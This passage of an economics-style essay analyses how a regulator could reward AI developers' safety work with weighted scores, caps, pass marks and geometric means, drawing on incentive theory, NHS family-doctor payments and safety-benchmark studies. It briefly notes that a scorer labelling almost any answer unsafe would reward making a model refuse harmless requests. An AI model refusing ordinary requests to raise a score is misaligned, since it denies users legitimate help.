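The firm cut the commission by at least half, but the leaders moved only about 5% of their billable time. In the square-root example, doubling one weight moved 30 of 100 people. The tasks in that example are perfect substitutes, whereas a senior lawyer probably cannot hand over every client or spend unlimited hours mentoring. AI developers might likewise shift only a little of their effort in response to a large change in a regulator's weights, especially if different safety tasks needed different specialists.

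The study has no comparison group because the firm changed the pay of all its team leaders at once. A four-quarter recession also overlapped with the new plan, and Bartel and colleagues could adjust for it only statistically. They calculated non-billable time by subtracting billable hours from total hours. The figures therefore do not show how the leaders divided that time between training, meetings and conferences, or whether the five weights in the bonus were well chosen.

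### Reporting several measures without a single score

Since good weights are hard to find, a regulator might prefer not to combine its metrics. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco recommend "metrics pluralism", a set of measures that constrain one another and each cover one aspect of a system. For an automated hiring system, these might be how accurately it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects people from different groups at equal rates, and whether it works equally well on different sets of applicants. Such goals often conflict, and someone still has to make a judgement, but separate measures show conflicts that a single score would hide. Gasser and colleagues also argue that a single score makes people overconfident.

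The 100-staff example shows how much information a total can leave out. With the original metrics, the two scores add up to 84.9 whether the developer puts 50 people on each or 98 on A and 2 on B. A regulator that multiplies the scores would value the first result more than three times as much as the second.

But separate measures still have implicit weights if they have consequences. The weight of each measure is whatever the developer gains from one more point on it. Suppose a regulator publishes the scores on A and B, pays nothing for either and does not combine them. If customers respond so that an extra point on A brings in $300,000 of sales and an extra point on B brings in $100,000, the developer will put 97 of its 100 people on A. The customers have then set the weights instead of the regulator. In the nursing homes that Lu studied, publishing separate quality measures was enough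 to shift effort towards them.

The same applies if officials look at all the measures and use their judgement. Suppose permission to release a model is worth $500 million to a developer. If one more point on A raises its chance of approval by 0.4 percentage points, that point is worth $2 million. If one more point on B raises it by 0.1 percentage points, that point is worth $500,000. The developer has to guess these figures from past decisions and may guess badly, but it will still compare them when it assigns staff.

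One advantage of judgement over fixed weights is that officials can give more importance to whichever measure is currently worst, or respond to a trade-off that nobody foresaw when the regulator wrote the rules. Developers who expect this have a reason not to neglect any measure too badly.

A single score can also be designed to allow for manipulation. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) describes a model by Ball (2020) in which agents differ in how easily they can manipulate each of several features, and the designer looks for the weights that make a combined score most informative. Under certain conditions, a decision-maker who can commit to a rule in advance should respond less to every feature than one who cannot. This could mean that a regulator should promise smaller rewards for all its metrics, although Ball's aim is to learn more about the agents rather than to improve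 how they divide their effort.

A regulator can report each measure separately, as Gasser and colleagues recommend, and still publicly set the reward for a point on each one. This keeps the information that a total would hide, without leaving customers to set the weights or developers to guess how officials will weigh the measures.

### The size of a point depends on the test

A weight sets how much each point on a metric counts, so it means little unless the size of a point is stable. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested this with five popular benchmarks of how models respond to harmful requests. All five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies. Each has a set of prompts and a scorer, usually another AI model instructed to judge whether a response is unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran every set of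 prompts with every scorer on 13 open models. They generated each response once and gave it to all five scorers, so any difference between scorers came from the scoring.

On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer labeled 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four scorers labeled about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses unsafe. Across the whole study, the unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat as suggestive evidence because the sample is small.

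The choice of scorer affects the weight a metric needs. Suppose a month of work removes a quarter of the unsafe responses that each scorer finds on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts. The measured rate falls by 11 points with the scorer that started at 45% and by 3 points with the one that started at 12%. To pay the same for that work, the regulator would need a weight almost four times as high with the second scorer, which defines harm more strictly. A separate problem is that the ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost any answer as unsafe, so a developer paid by that score could earn points by making its model refuse more requests, whether or not they were harmful.

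The choice of benchmark also affects which developers earn the most. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under every combination of prompts and scorer, but the models in between moved a lot. One model adapted for finance moved across 9 of the 13 positions. The average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. A regulator that gave privacy a high weight could therefore reward quite different models, and different work, depending on which privacy test it used.

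Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested four standard open models with at most 9 billion parameters, three that had been altered to stop refusing requests, and six adapted by other users, but none of the leading commercial models. They also did not separate the effect of the scoring model from the effect of its instructions. The study covers harmful requests, so the figures may not apply to tests of honesty or sabotage, although many of those tests also rely on AI graders. According to earlier work that Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite, scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer might earn some of its points by building a more capable model.

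A regulator would have to fix the prompts, the scorer and the threshold before it could choose sensible weights, because developers who picked their own scorer could change the size of a point. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also suggest that AI judges may need regular recalibration as models give longer answers or mix a refusal with an explanation. Each recalibration can change the size of a point and therefore the marginal reward. The regulator could reduce this effect by running the old and new judges on the same stored responses and adjusting the weight to offset the difference.

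### How often to change the weights

If a regulator never changes its weights, they become less accurate as developers build new tools. But if developers expect frequent changes, they have less reason to build the tools. In the 100-staff example, the tool that doubles results on A raises the developer's payment by about $66 million a year while the weights stay at 1 and 2. Suppose the tool costs $100 million. If the developer expects the regulator to halve A's weight after one year, it will not build the tool, because it would lose money. If it expects the change after two years, it will build the tool and receive about $132 million in extra payments, but for those two years 80 people will work on A and only 20 on B. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, because good results lead to harder terms later.

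The regulator could avoid penalising the developer for building the tool by doubling B's weight instead of halving A's. This would also restore the even split, and the developer would earn $113 million a year more than it did before it built the tool. But the regulator would have to pay that extra amount every year, and still more after each new invention.

Developers can also change the timing of their work when they expect rewards to change. IZA World of Labor describes a software company whose salespeople earned a higher commission rate on a deal if they had already closed other deals that quarter. Completed deals spiked on the last day of the quarter, and salespeople having a bad quarter had a reason to delay deals until the next one. Discounts were above 35% at the start and end of the quarter and below 30% in the middle. The company lost 6% to 8% of its revenue to unnecessarily low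 prices.

Similarly, an AI developer that expected the weight on honesty to double in January might hold back a more honest model that was ready in November, leaving users with the less honest one for two more months. The temptation to wait is strongest if the regulator pays once for each improvement. If the regulator paid every month for the level of the score, the developer would lose two months of higher payments by waiting.

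Keeping the weights secret would make it harder for developers to time their work. In a model by Ederer and colleagues, it can also stop them from concentrating on the task they find easiest. But Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that information about a scoring rule tends to leak through the decisions based on it, and that secrecy favours insiders. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends their approach to agents who do not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect their scores. Such agents may put effort into the wrong work, so a regulator that hides its weights also gives up some control over how developers respond.

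A more practical option is to publish in advance the rule for changing the weights. Gasser and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI, in which the US Food and Drug Administration asks for a plan stating beforehand how a device will change and how its makers will check each change. A regulator of AI developers could announce, for example, that it will review the weights every two years and that each change will apply only to work begun afterwards. Developers could then calculate whether a new tool was worth building.

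Some changes cannot wait for a scheduled review. Gasser and colleagues list warning signs that a metric has stopped working, including a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, and improvements on the test that do not appear in real use. They also recommend sunset clauses, under which a metric expires unless someone shows that it still works. When scores approach their maximum, another month of work adds fewer points, so the marginal reward falls even if the weight stays the same. The regulator might want to raise the weight to keep people on the task, which would make sense if the remaining failures are real and serious. But if developers have mostly learned to pass the test, a higher weight would reward more practice at passing it, and the regulator would do better to replace the metric.

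## Capping rewards and requiring balance

Under a weighted sum, a developer can always make up for a low score on one metric with a high score on another. Better weights only change how high the other score must be. A regulator that needs some performance on every metric can instead cap the reward for each one, or make the reward for one metric depend on the scores on the others.

### Four rules for the same 100 people

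The developer with 100 safety staff scores 8√a points on metric A if it assigns a people to it, and 4√b points on metric B if it assigns b people. If the two metrics are weighted equally, the developer puts 80 people on A and 20 on B, but the regulator wants 50 on each.

Suppose the regulator keeps the equal weights but pays nothing for points on A above a *cap* of 56.6, the score that 50 people achieve. Each additional person earns the developer more on A than on B until A reaches the cap, and nothing on A after that, so the developer puts 50 people on A and the other 50 on B.

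The regulator can instead set a *pass mark* on every metric, paying a fixed sum if all the scores reach their minimum levels and nothing if any of them falls short. With pass marks of 56 on A and 28 on B, the developer needs 49 people on each metric and has two left over. Pass marks of 40 and 20 would take only 25 people on each, and the developer could earn nothing more by using the other half of its staff. Pass marks of 64 and 32 would take 64 people on each, so the developer could not pass and would have no financial reason to put anyone on either metric.

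The regulator could also pay only for the lowest score, at a fixed price per point. The developer then does best by making the two scores equal, which takes 20 people on A and 80 on B and gives 35.8 points on each. B gets most of the staff because the rule equalises points rather than effort, and points on B are harder to earn. The product of the scores is 1,280, the same as with equal weights and no cap. To get an even split of staff, the regulator would have to count each point on B twice before comparing the scores, which requires the same knowledge as setting good weights.

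The last rule pays for the *geometric mean*, which for two scores is the square root of their product:

√(8√a × 4√b) = √32 × (ab)^¼.

The geometric mean is largest when a and b are equal, so the developer puts 50 people on each. The units don't affect the best split. If the regulator multiplied all scores on A by ten, the geometric mean would be √10 times as large for every split.

The table shows how the developer divides its staff under each rule. It also shows the split after the developer builds the tool that doubles its results on A, and the split at the second company, which scores 4√a and 8√b. The regulator keeps each rule the same in all three cases.

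| Rule | Staff on A and B | After the tool | Second company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 80 and 20 | 94 and 6 | 20 and 80 |
| Same sum, cap on A at 56.6 | 50 and 50 | 12.5 and 87.5 | 20 and 80 |
| Pass marks of 56 and 28 | 49 and 49, 2 spare | 12 and 49, 39 spare | Cannot pass |
| Lowest score | 20 and 80 | 6 and 94 | 80 and 20 |
| Geometric mean | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |

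The cap goes out of date as badly as a weight does, but in the opposite direction. After the tool, 12.5 people can reach the cap on A, and everyone else moves to B. At the second company the cap has no effect, because even 100 people would score only 40 on A. The geometric mean gives an even split in all three cases without any information about staff productivity.

The split of staff depends on how quickly returns diminish. If scores on A rise with staff to the power 0.9 and scores on B to the power 0.5, a developer maximizing the geometric mean puts 64 people on A and 36 on B. The split also depends on where each scale starts. If a model already scores 20 points on B before anyone works on it, so that B's score is 4√b + 20, the developer puts about 65 people on A and 35 on B, because a further point on B is now a smaller percentage gain. A regulator that scored honesty as the share of honest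 runs would get a different split from one that scored the improvement since last year.

Caps and geometric means work better than weights when metrics are linear. In the earlier linear example, with 4 points per person on A and 1 on B, weights could not reliably produce an even split. A cap of 200 points on A puts 50 people on each task, and setting it 10% too high moves only five people. With the square-root metrics, however, a 10% error in the cap moves about ten people, while a 10% error in the weights moves about five.

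The rules also differ in how much a developer loses by departing from an even split. If it moves ten people from B to A, its payment falls by 0.5% under weights of 1 and 2, by 1.0% under the geometric mean, by 3.5% under the cap and by 100% under the pass marks.

### Where the spare staff go

The cap on A sent people to B because B was the only other work that paid. In the earlier example where each person could earn the company $500,000 on product work, the developer kept 64 people on A and 16 on B. There, the cap moves 14 people from A to products and none to B, because a seventeenth person on B would earn the company slightly less than $500,000.

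When a regulator caps the rewards for both metrics, a developer may have safety staff whose work can no longer increase its reward from the scorecard. If it has 120 safety staff and needs 50 people to reach the cap on each metric, the other 20 could look for dangers that no metric covers, or they could make the company's next model more capable. The scorecard rewards neither, so the company will assign them based on its other rewards, including what the market pays for capability.

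If the developer cares about unmeasured safety work, though, caps can help a lot. In the earlier example where the unmeasured task U was five times as important as A or B, the developer put about 33 people on each task, for a true value of 40.4. If the regulator caps A and B at the scores that ten people achieve, the developer puts ten people on each and 80 on U. True value rises to 51.0, close to the maximum of 52.0.

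If U is only as important as the other two tasks, the same caps lead to the ideal split of 33 people per task. The developer goes well past both caps, even though it earns no further reward for doing so, because only its own concern for safety determines where it assigns the last people. As before, this assumes a fixed safety staff of 100, and low caps give a company little reason to hire more.

### Rewarding only balanced success

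In *Adverse Specialization*, MacDonald and Marx (2001) study an agent whose activities are substitutes for the agent and complements for the principal. A regulator that multiplies two scores is in this position if the same people do both kinds of work. MacDonald and Marx find that the best pay scheme must make the activities complements for the agent too, which it does by giving large rewards only for success on several dimensions.

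To see why this helps, suppose a developer divides 100 people between two tasks, and each person adds one percentage point to their task's chance of success. If the regulator pays $100 million for each success, the developer expects $100 million however it divides them. If the regulator instead pays $400 million only when both tasks succeed, an even split still brings an expected $100 million, but an 80 to 20 split brings $64 million and putting everyone on one task brings nothing.

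The joint payment also works when the regulator misjudges the difficulty of the tasks. If each person on B adds only 0.9 percentage points, the developer puts everyone on A under separate payments, but still splits them evenly under the joint payment. The drawback is that the joint payment is riskier for the developer. Even if it splits its people evenly, as the regulator wanted, it has a three in four chance of receiving nothing, compared with one in four under separate payments.

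The best scheme in MacDonald and Marx's model is typically *nonmonotone*, meaning that a better result can sometimes lower pay. Such a scheme would be hard to use with AI developers, who can easily make a score worse on purpose. Holmström notes in his Nobel lecture that if an agent can destroy output, the only relevant schemes are those in which pay never falls as results improve. All four rules above meet that condition, so a regulator could use them to reward balance without punishing a higher score.

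### Gaming around a threshold

Caps and pass marks both have a level at which the reward for one more point suddenly changes. In theory, this can be an advantage. Holmström describes a result by the economist James Mirrlees for an agent that chooses its effort once and whose result also depends on luck, which follows a bell curve. The principal can get as close as it likes to the ideal outcome by setting a very lenient pass mark and punishing failure very harshly. A hard-working agent would rarely score below such a low mark, so failure is strong evidence of slacking, and an agent that works hard is unlikely to be punished.

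Holmström calls this example extremely unrealistic because real agents can watch their progress. A salesperson might get a bonus for passing a monthly sales target. If she is far short of the target near the end of the month, or has already passed it, she may delay sales to get a head start on the next one. Under a linear scheme, each additional sale earns the same amount, so she gains nothing by moving a sale to another month.

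Holmström and Milgrom formalized this argument in 1987. In their model, the agent makes either one sale or none in each period and chooses its effort after seeing all the earlier results. Under certain assumptions about the agent's costs and attitude to risk, the best contract pays the same bonus for every sale, whenever it happens, so total pay is linear in total sales.

A developer can also run the tests itself and see its results as it goes along. Suppose a regulator requires a misaligned-outcome rate of 5% or less in 500 runs, and the model's true rate is 6%. The model will pass by luck about one time in five. If the developer can take the test five times and submit the best result, it will pass about two times in three. Under a linear reward, submitting the best of five results would improve the measured rate by only about 1.2 percentage points and would increase the reward in proportion.

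The argument for linear rewards doesn't solve the problem of balance, because a fixed reward per point on each metric lets a developer neglect one of them. The geometric mean is a possible compromise. It has no threshold for a developer to stop just above, but the reward for a point on one metric still rises with the score on the other.

English hospitals provide good evidence of how organisations behave near a threshold. From the winter of 2016/17, the National Health Service (NHS) paid trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals, for vaccinating enough of their frontline staff against flu. An average trust could earn up to about £1.4 million. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* (Liaqat, Gallier and colleagues, 2021) compared the four winters before the payments began with the four after.

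The median trust's vaccination rate rose from between 46% and 58% of staff in the earlier winters to between 71% and 80% in the later ones. But trusts also bunched just above the target in every winter with the payment and in none of the winters without it. The bunching followed the target as it moved from 75% to 70%, back to 75% and then to 80%. When the target fell to 70%, nine of the 21 trusts that had finished no more than two percentage points above the old target finished no more than two points above the new one, so their rates must have fallen by at least three points.

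The bunching mostly appeared towards the end of each season, as expected if trusts were watching their progress. Liaqat and colleagues could not tell whether the trusts just above the line had vaccinated more people, kept better records or distorted their figures. They found no bunching at the lower targets for partial payment. This is only weak evidence that smaller steps cause less gaming, because nearly all trusts easily passed the lowest of these targets.

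### The doctors' points

The largest test of capped rewards is probably the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which the UK introduced for family doctors in 2004. It linked up to 25% of their income to 76 indicators of clinical care and 70 of organisation and patient experience. The designers chose so many indicators partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few activities.

Each clinical indicator has a lower and an upper threshold, and the practice earns

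points = (achievement − lower threshold) / (upper threshold − lower threshold) × maximum points.

In the 2026/27 scheme, for example, one indicator is the share of non-frail patients under 80 with heart disease or a past stroke whose blood pressure is under control. It is worth up to 41 points, with thresholds of 40% and 90%. A practice that controls blood pressure in 65% of these patients earns 20.5 points. Going above 90% earns no extra points, so the upper threshold is a cap. According to *Socioeconomic inequalities in the quality of care for long-term conditions in England*, the maximum payment for each indicator broadly reflects the effort required rather than the expected health gain. Setting maximum payments this way is roughly what a regulator would do to equalise marginal rewards.

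The original caps ranged from 50% to 90% of eligible patients. *Mind the gap!* (Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues, 2008) compared the share of the maximum payment that 8,407 English practices earned with the share of patients who received the care. The gap averaged 13.3 percentage points. The caps accounted for 52% of it, and the rest came from patients whom doctors had excluded, for instance because a drug was unsuitable. For beta blockers in heart disease, which had a 50% cap, the gap was 48 points.

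Fleetcroft and colleagues concluded that all the caps should rise to 100%, since doctors could already exclude unsuitable patients. Their figures show how much care the scheme gave doctors no extra reward for providing, but they don't show that doctors stopped at the caps. Many practices exceeded the caps without extra pay. *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach* found the same in a small sample of practices, where doctors gave the care to the vast majority of patients even when the cap was fairly low.

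Caps affected doctors' behaviour to some extent. In *The Tougher the Better*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2015) studied Scottish practices after some caps went up in April 2006, comparing the affected indicators with those whose payment schedules had not changed. OHE's summary of the study, *Using Performance Thresholds to Affect GP Behaviour*, reports that the higher caps improved performance by 1.77% on average, with significantly larger gains among low performers. The small effect suggests that professional habits, or the limits of what patients would accept, mattered more than the caps for most practices.

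Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, followed 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to find out what happened to care outside the scheme. They chose 23 rewarded and 19 unrewarded activities, extended their 2000–2003 trends forward, and compared these projections with what doctors did. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

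| Activity | First year of the scheme | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement, such as recording blood pressure | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Rewarded prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unrewarded prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The differences for unrewarded care were not statistically significant in the first year, but they were in the third. Most practices passed most of the caps in the first year, and the rewarded activities improved only slowly after that. From then on, unrewarded care did worse than its earlier trend, though it would be expected to do better if the caps had freed effort for it.

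Other possible explanations for the slowdown in rewarded care are that practices had reached the limit of what they could achieve, or that the first-year jump partly reflected better record-keeping. Five of the six largest gains were in recording whether patients smoked, which is easy and which only the practice itself checks.

The shortfall in unrewarded care also depends on the projections. The scheme started everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, and some of the earlier trends were too steep to last. Among patients with high blood pressure, the share with a blood glucose record rose from 25% in 2000/01 to 78% in 2006/07, short of the projected 91%. Unrewarded care as a whole was still improving in the third year. The study is therefore decent evidence that the scheme drew some attention away from other care, but not that other care got worse in absolute terms.

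The scheme is now much smaller. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) lists 43 indicators worth 582 points, with caps between 30% and 97%. Three recent changes show problems that a regulator of AI developers would also face.

For the first change, NHS England raised the cap on an indicator for assessing stroke risk from 90% to 95% and left its 12 points unchanged. Practices between 90% and 95% now have a reason to keep improving. But raising a cap without adding points also lowers the weight on each percentage point of achievement. The 12 points now cover 55 percentage points instead of 50, so each percentage point is worth 9% less to practices that were already below the old cap.

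The second change helps practices that are far below the lower threshold. For one measles vaccination indicator, a practice earns nothing under the standard rule until it has vaccinated 86% of children. NHS England now also pays for improvements of more than five percentage points over the practice's own past average, and uses whichever calculation gives more points. A practice that went from 50% to 60% would previously have earned nothing, but can now earn 5 of the 18 points. An AI developer with a very poor honesty score could need a similar reward for progress, because it might otherwise decide that the pass mark was out of reach.

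The BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)*, a page for members of the doctors' union, describes the third change, a new diabetes indicator that counts a patient only if they have had all eight recommended checks. Suppose a practice carries out each check for 90% of patients and misses checks independently. Only 43% of its patients will have had all eight, which earns 2 of the 10 points. If the scheme paid for the eight checks separately with the same thresholds of 35% and 75%, the practice would earn the full amount. The joint rule gives doctors a strong reason to finish the last check, but no reward for the first seven if they expect to miss the eighth.

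### The geometric mean in the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index, which combines a country's life expectancy, education and income, each scaled to a number between 0 and 1. The index was the ordinary average of these three numbers until 2010, and since then it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product (Anand 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). The UNDP changed the formula because the old one treated the components as perfect substitutes.

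Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy under the index's new formula. For Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the data, it was $0.51 a year, less than 0.3% of average income. For Liberia it was $5.51, and for the richest countries about $9,000. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. The switch to a geometric mean lowered the implied value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

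This happens because, with a geometric mean, a 1% rise in any component adds the same amount to the index. Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero, so a tiny amount of money raised it by a large percentage. Life expectancy was much further from the bottom of its scale, so an extra year raised its score by only a few percent. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) also reports that the new index gives extra schooling a value many times its economic return.

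According to Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Francisco Rodriguez defended the index on the UNDP's side by arguing that such trade-offs are irrelevant to it and that it is wrong even to calculate them. Ravallion found this hard to reconcile with Rodriguez's view that the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Both views may be reasonable for an index that only describes countries, but when a scorecard pays companies, its trade-offs are their incentives, and a developer will calculate them even if the regulator does not.

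Suppose a developer scores 80 on keeping within permissions and 1 on honesty. Under a geometric mean, its overall score would stay the same if its permissions score fell to 40 and its honesty score rose to 2. The regulator might well consider that a terrible trade. The geometric mean protects a neglected metric when scores are roughly balanced, but it can give too little weight to the other metrics when one score is very low. A pass mark on permissions would prevent this trade, and so would an honesty scale that starts further below the developer's current score.

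### Pass marks in AI governance

Current AI rules and proposals mostly work like pass marks. Under the European Code of Practice, a good result on one risk does not make up for an unacceptable result on another. However, each developer sets its own criteria, so it has some control over how much work it takes to pass.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a stricter version. A regulator would score each planned use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. For high-risk uses, the system would have to reach the threshold on every dimension to get a licence. Saparning compares this to aviation, where a mechanically sound aircraft can be grounded because its documents are not in order.

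For uses where safety is critical, Saparning would also require the lower end of each score's confidence interval to pass the threshold. This would make lucky passes much rarer. In the earlier example with 500 runs and a limit of 5%, a developer would have to measure a rate of about 3.4% or less to be confident, at the usual 95% level, that the true rate was below 5%. A model with a true rate of 6% would get such a result less than once in 100 attempts. However, some models with acceptable true rates would fail, or their developers would have to pay for more runs.

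The proposal allows other rules in some settings. For low-risk administrative uses, a regulator could combine the dimensions in a weighted sum, which would again let developers trade one off against another. It could also approve a system with conditions, such as closer monitoring or a human veto, so that a developer just below a pass mark would not lose everything.

A pass mark suits a decision about release, because the regulator has to say yes or no, but it is less suited to encouraging safety work beyond the minimum. If a licence requires 40 points on A and 20 on B, the developer in the example needs only 50 of its 100 people to get it. The regulator could keep those minimums for the licence and also pay for the geometric mean of the two scores. If adding a person always raised the payment by more than that person could earn elsewhere, all 100 people would stay in safety work, with 50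 of them working on each metric.

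## Safety work that no metric captures

Caps, pass marks and geometric means all change what a developer earns from its scores. Looking for dangers nobody has yet described doesn't change those scores, so a developer earns nothing for it under any of these rules. A regulator can encourage such work only indirectly, for example by making other work less attractive or by having someone else do it. The most drastic option is to stop paying for scores altogether, which is the best choice under some conditions.

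### When the best reward is zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this in their Proposition 1, using their example of the builder, whose speed the owner can measure but whose care the owner cannot. The proof rests on four assumptions:

- Careful work is essential. Without any of it, the job is worth nothing to the owner, however fast the builder finishes.
- Speed and care are perfect substitutes.
- The builder will put in a certain amount of effort without a bonus, and only effort beyond that amount is a burden.
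- If several ways of dividing the effort suit the builder equally well, the builder follows the owner's wishes.

Under a fixed wage, the builder puts in the amount of effort they would give without being paid for more, and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the owner can ask for the most valuable mix of speed and care and get it.

If the owner adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder spends every hour on speed. The builder may work longer than before, but the job is now worthless, and somebody has to pay for the extra hours.

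A penalty for speed fails too, because it leads the builder to do only careful work. Under a fixed wage, the owner could have had careful work and some speed. The fixed wage is therefore better than any bonus or penalty, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, so measuring speed more accurately would not make a bonus worthwhile.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. They concede that the bonuses may also be rare in home renovation because homeowners often change the design during the work, which would nullify a deadline.

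Fast-food chains show a similar pattern. Franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra sale after royalties, while managers of company-owned stores typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee owns the business and so has a reason to protect its long-term value, which is hard to measure and which a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect. These cases fit the theory, but they don't test it against rival theories.

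### Do the assumptions fit AI developers?

Applied literally, Proposition 1 requires all of a developer's safety work to be worthless if nobody there looks for unknown dangers. This is clearly false for everyday harms, since a model that refuses to help with fraud still protects people. It is more plausible for catastrophes, where one missed danger could outweigh everything else. But a developer can learn from dangers that others discover, so the search is probably more essential to the industry than to any single developer.

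Treating safety tasks as perfect substitutes is a fair approximation only in the short run. Over several years the tasks compete less with each other, so the regulator should usually reward measured work weakly rather than not at all.

Some evidence suggests that developers do safety work that no regulator rewards. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that build its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others.

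No scorecard rewarded these moves, but Anthropic may have had other incentives. It had just listed its shares, protesters had gathered outside its headquarters, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it. The moves also don't show how much of the effort went to unmeasured work, and one result the company reported, more than 18,000 security issues found and fixed, is easy to count.

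A developer might also look for unknown dangers because it could be liable for the harm they cause. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that liability alone cannot ensure safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

The assumption that the agent follows instructions is the hardest to defend. A regulator can ask a company to assign 33 people to look for unknown dangers. But if they find nothing, the regulator can't easily tell whether they searched badly or there was nothing to find. The company might then let them gradually shift to work that customers notice.

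Holmström concludes in his Nobel lecture that it is typically best to avoid strong financial incentives within firms, and sometimes not to pay for performance at all. But an employer can tell people what to do each day and watch whether they do it. A regulator has much less control over a company's work, so if it gives up rewards, it has fewer other ways to influence the company.

### How many safety staff the regulator can afford to lose

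If the unmeasured task is valuable but not essential, a regulator deciding whether to drop rewards has to weigh a better division of effort against a possible loss of effort. The earlier developer has 100 safety staff, and their work is worth √a + √b + √u when a, b and u people work on its three tasks, of which only A and B have metrics.

With equal rewards for A and B, a developer that cares only about the payments puts 50 people on each and none on U. The value is 2√50, or about 14.1.

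If the regulator drops the rewards and the N people who stay in safety work follow its wishes and divide themselves evenly, the value is 3√(N/3), which equals √(3N). This is more than 14.1 if N is at least 67, so the regulator can lose up to 33 of the 100 people and still get more value than it would with the rewards.

The threshold falls as U becomes more important. If the value is √a + √b + v√u and the remaining staff divide themselves in the best way, the regulator needs more than 200/(2 + v²) people to stay.

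| Importance of U (v) | Safety staff who must stay for no rewards to be better |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89 |
| 1 | 67 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 5 | 8 |

If U is essential, offering no rewards is better at any positive level of staffing. For example, if value is the product of the square roots of the number of people on each task, 100 people working only on A and B produce a value of 0, while three people with one on each task produce a value of 1.

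These comparisons all assume that the remaining people do some unmeasured work. If 67 people stayed but worked only on A and B, perhaps because customers care about those tasks, the value would be 11.6, and the regulator would have lost a third of the safety staff for no benefit.

### Customers and investors also pay

The bigger danger is that few people stay in safety work. In the earlier example, each person could earn the company $500,000 a year on product work. If the regulator paid nothing for safety, a company that cared only about money would move all 100 people to products. By contrast, the builder in Proposition 1 puts in unpaid effort partly because nobody else offers money for the same hours.

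Economists call this a *multiple-principal problem*, or common agency. A company answers to several principals, including customers, investors and more than one government, and responds to the sum of their rewards. A regulator that sets its own reward to zero therefore doesn't make the total reward zero. Proposition 1 requires the total reward from all principals to be zero for every competing task.

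Having several principals also makes oversight harder. Each government might leave expensive inspections to the others, or several might repeat the same inspection. A company can use one government's demands as an excuse for neglecting another's. Governments could reduce these problems by delegating the work to one regulator, but customers and investors would still reward companies by their own criteria.

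Amodei warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that market-like forces can also reward safety. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Such feedback could encourage some safety work that no metric captures, but only if recruits know about the work.

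Investors' reactions are hard to interpret. According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the market open after it announced the training delay. But a one-day price change doesn't show that investors wanted more safety work, because the company announced several things at once and investors may have expected the delay to be short.

### Two results that pull in opposite directions

Market rewards can reverse the advice to weaken incentives for measured safety work. A standard result in incentive theory is that if the incentive for one task is stuck too high, the principal should raise the incentives for its substitutes so that it doesn't draw too much effort away from them.

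The earlier cost function shows why. Let x be capability work and m be measured safety work, and let the company's cost be ½(x² + m²) + γxm, with γ between 0 and 1. Customers pay P for each unit of capability work, which is worth v_x to society. The regulator pays α for each unit of measured safety work, which is worth v_m. If the regulator wants to maximise the total value of the work minus its cost, and ignores measurement errors, the best reward is

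α = v_m + γ(P − v_x).

Each extra unit of safety work reduces capability work by γ units. If customers overpay for capability (P > v_x), the last units of capability work cost more than they are worth. Safety work then has the added benefit of reducing them, so the regulator should pay more for safety work than it is worth on its own.

Proposition 1 points the other way, because a higher reward for measured work also draws effort away from unmeasured work. To compare the two effects, add unmeasured safety work u, worth v_u per unit, and let each pair of tasks compete to the same degree γ. Each extra unit of measured work now reduces both capability work and unmeasured work by γ/(1 + γ) units. As long as the company does some of all three, the best reward is

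α = v_m + [γ/(1 + γ)] × (P − v_x − v_u).

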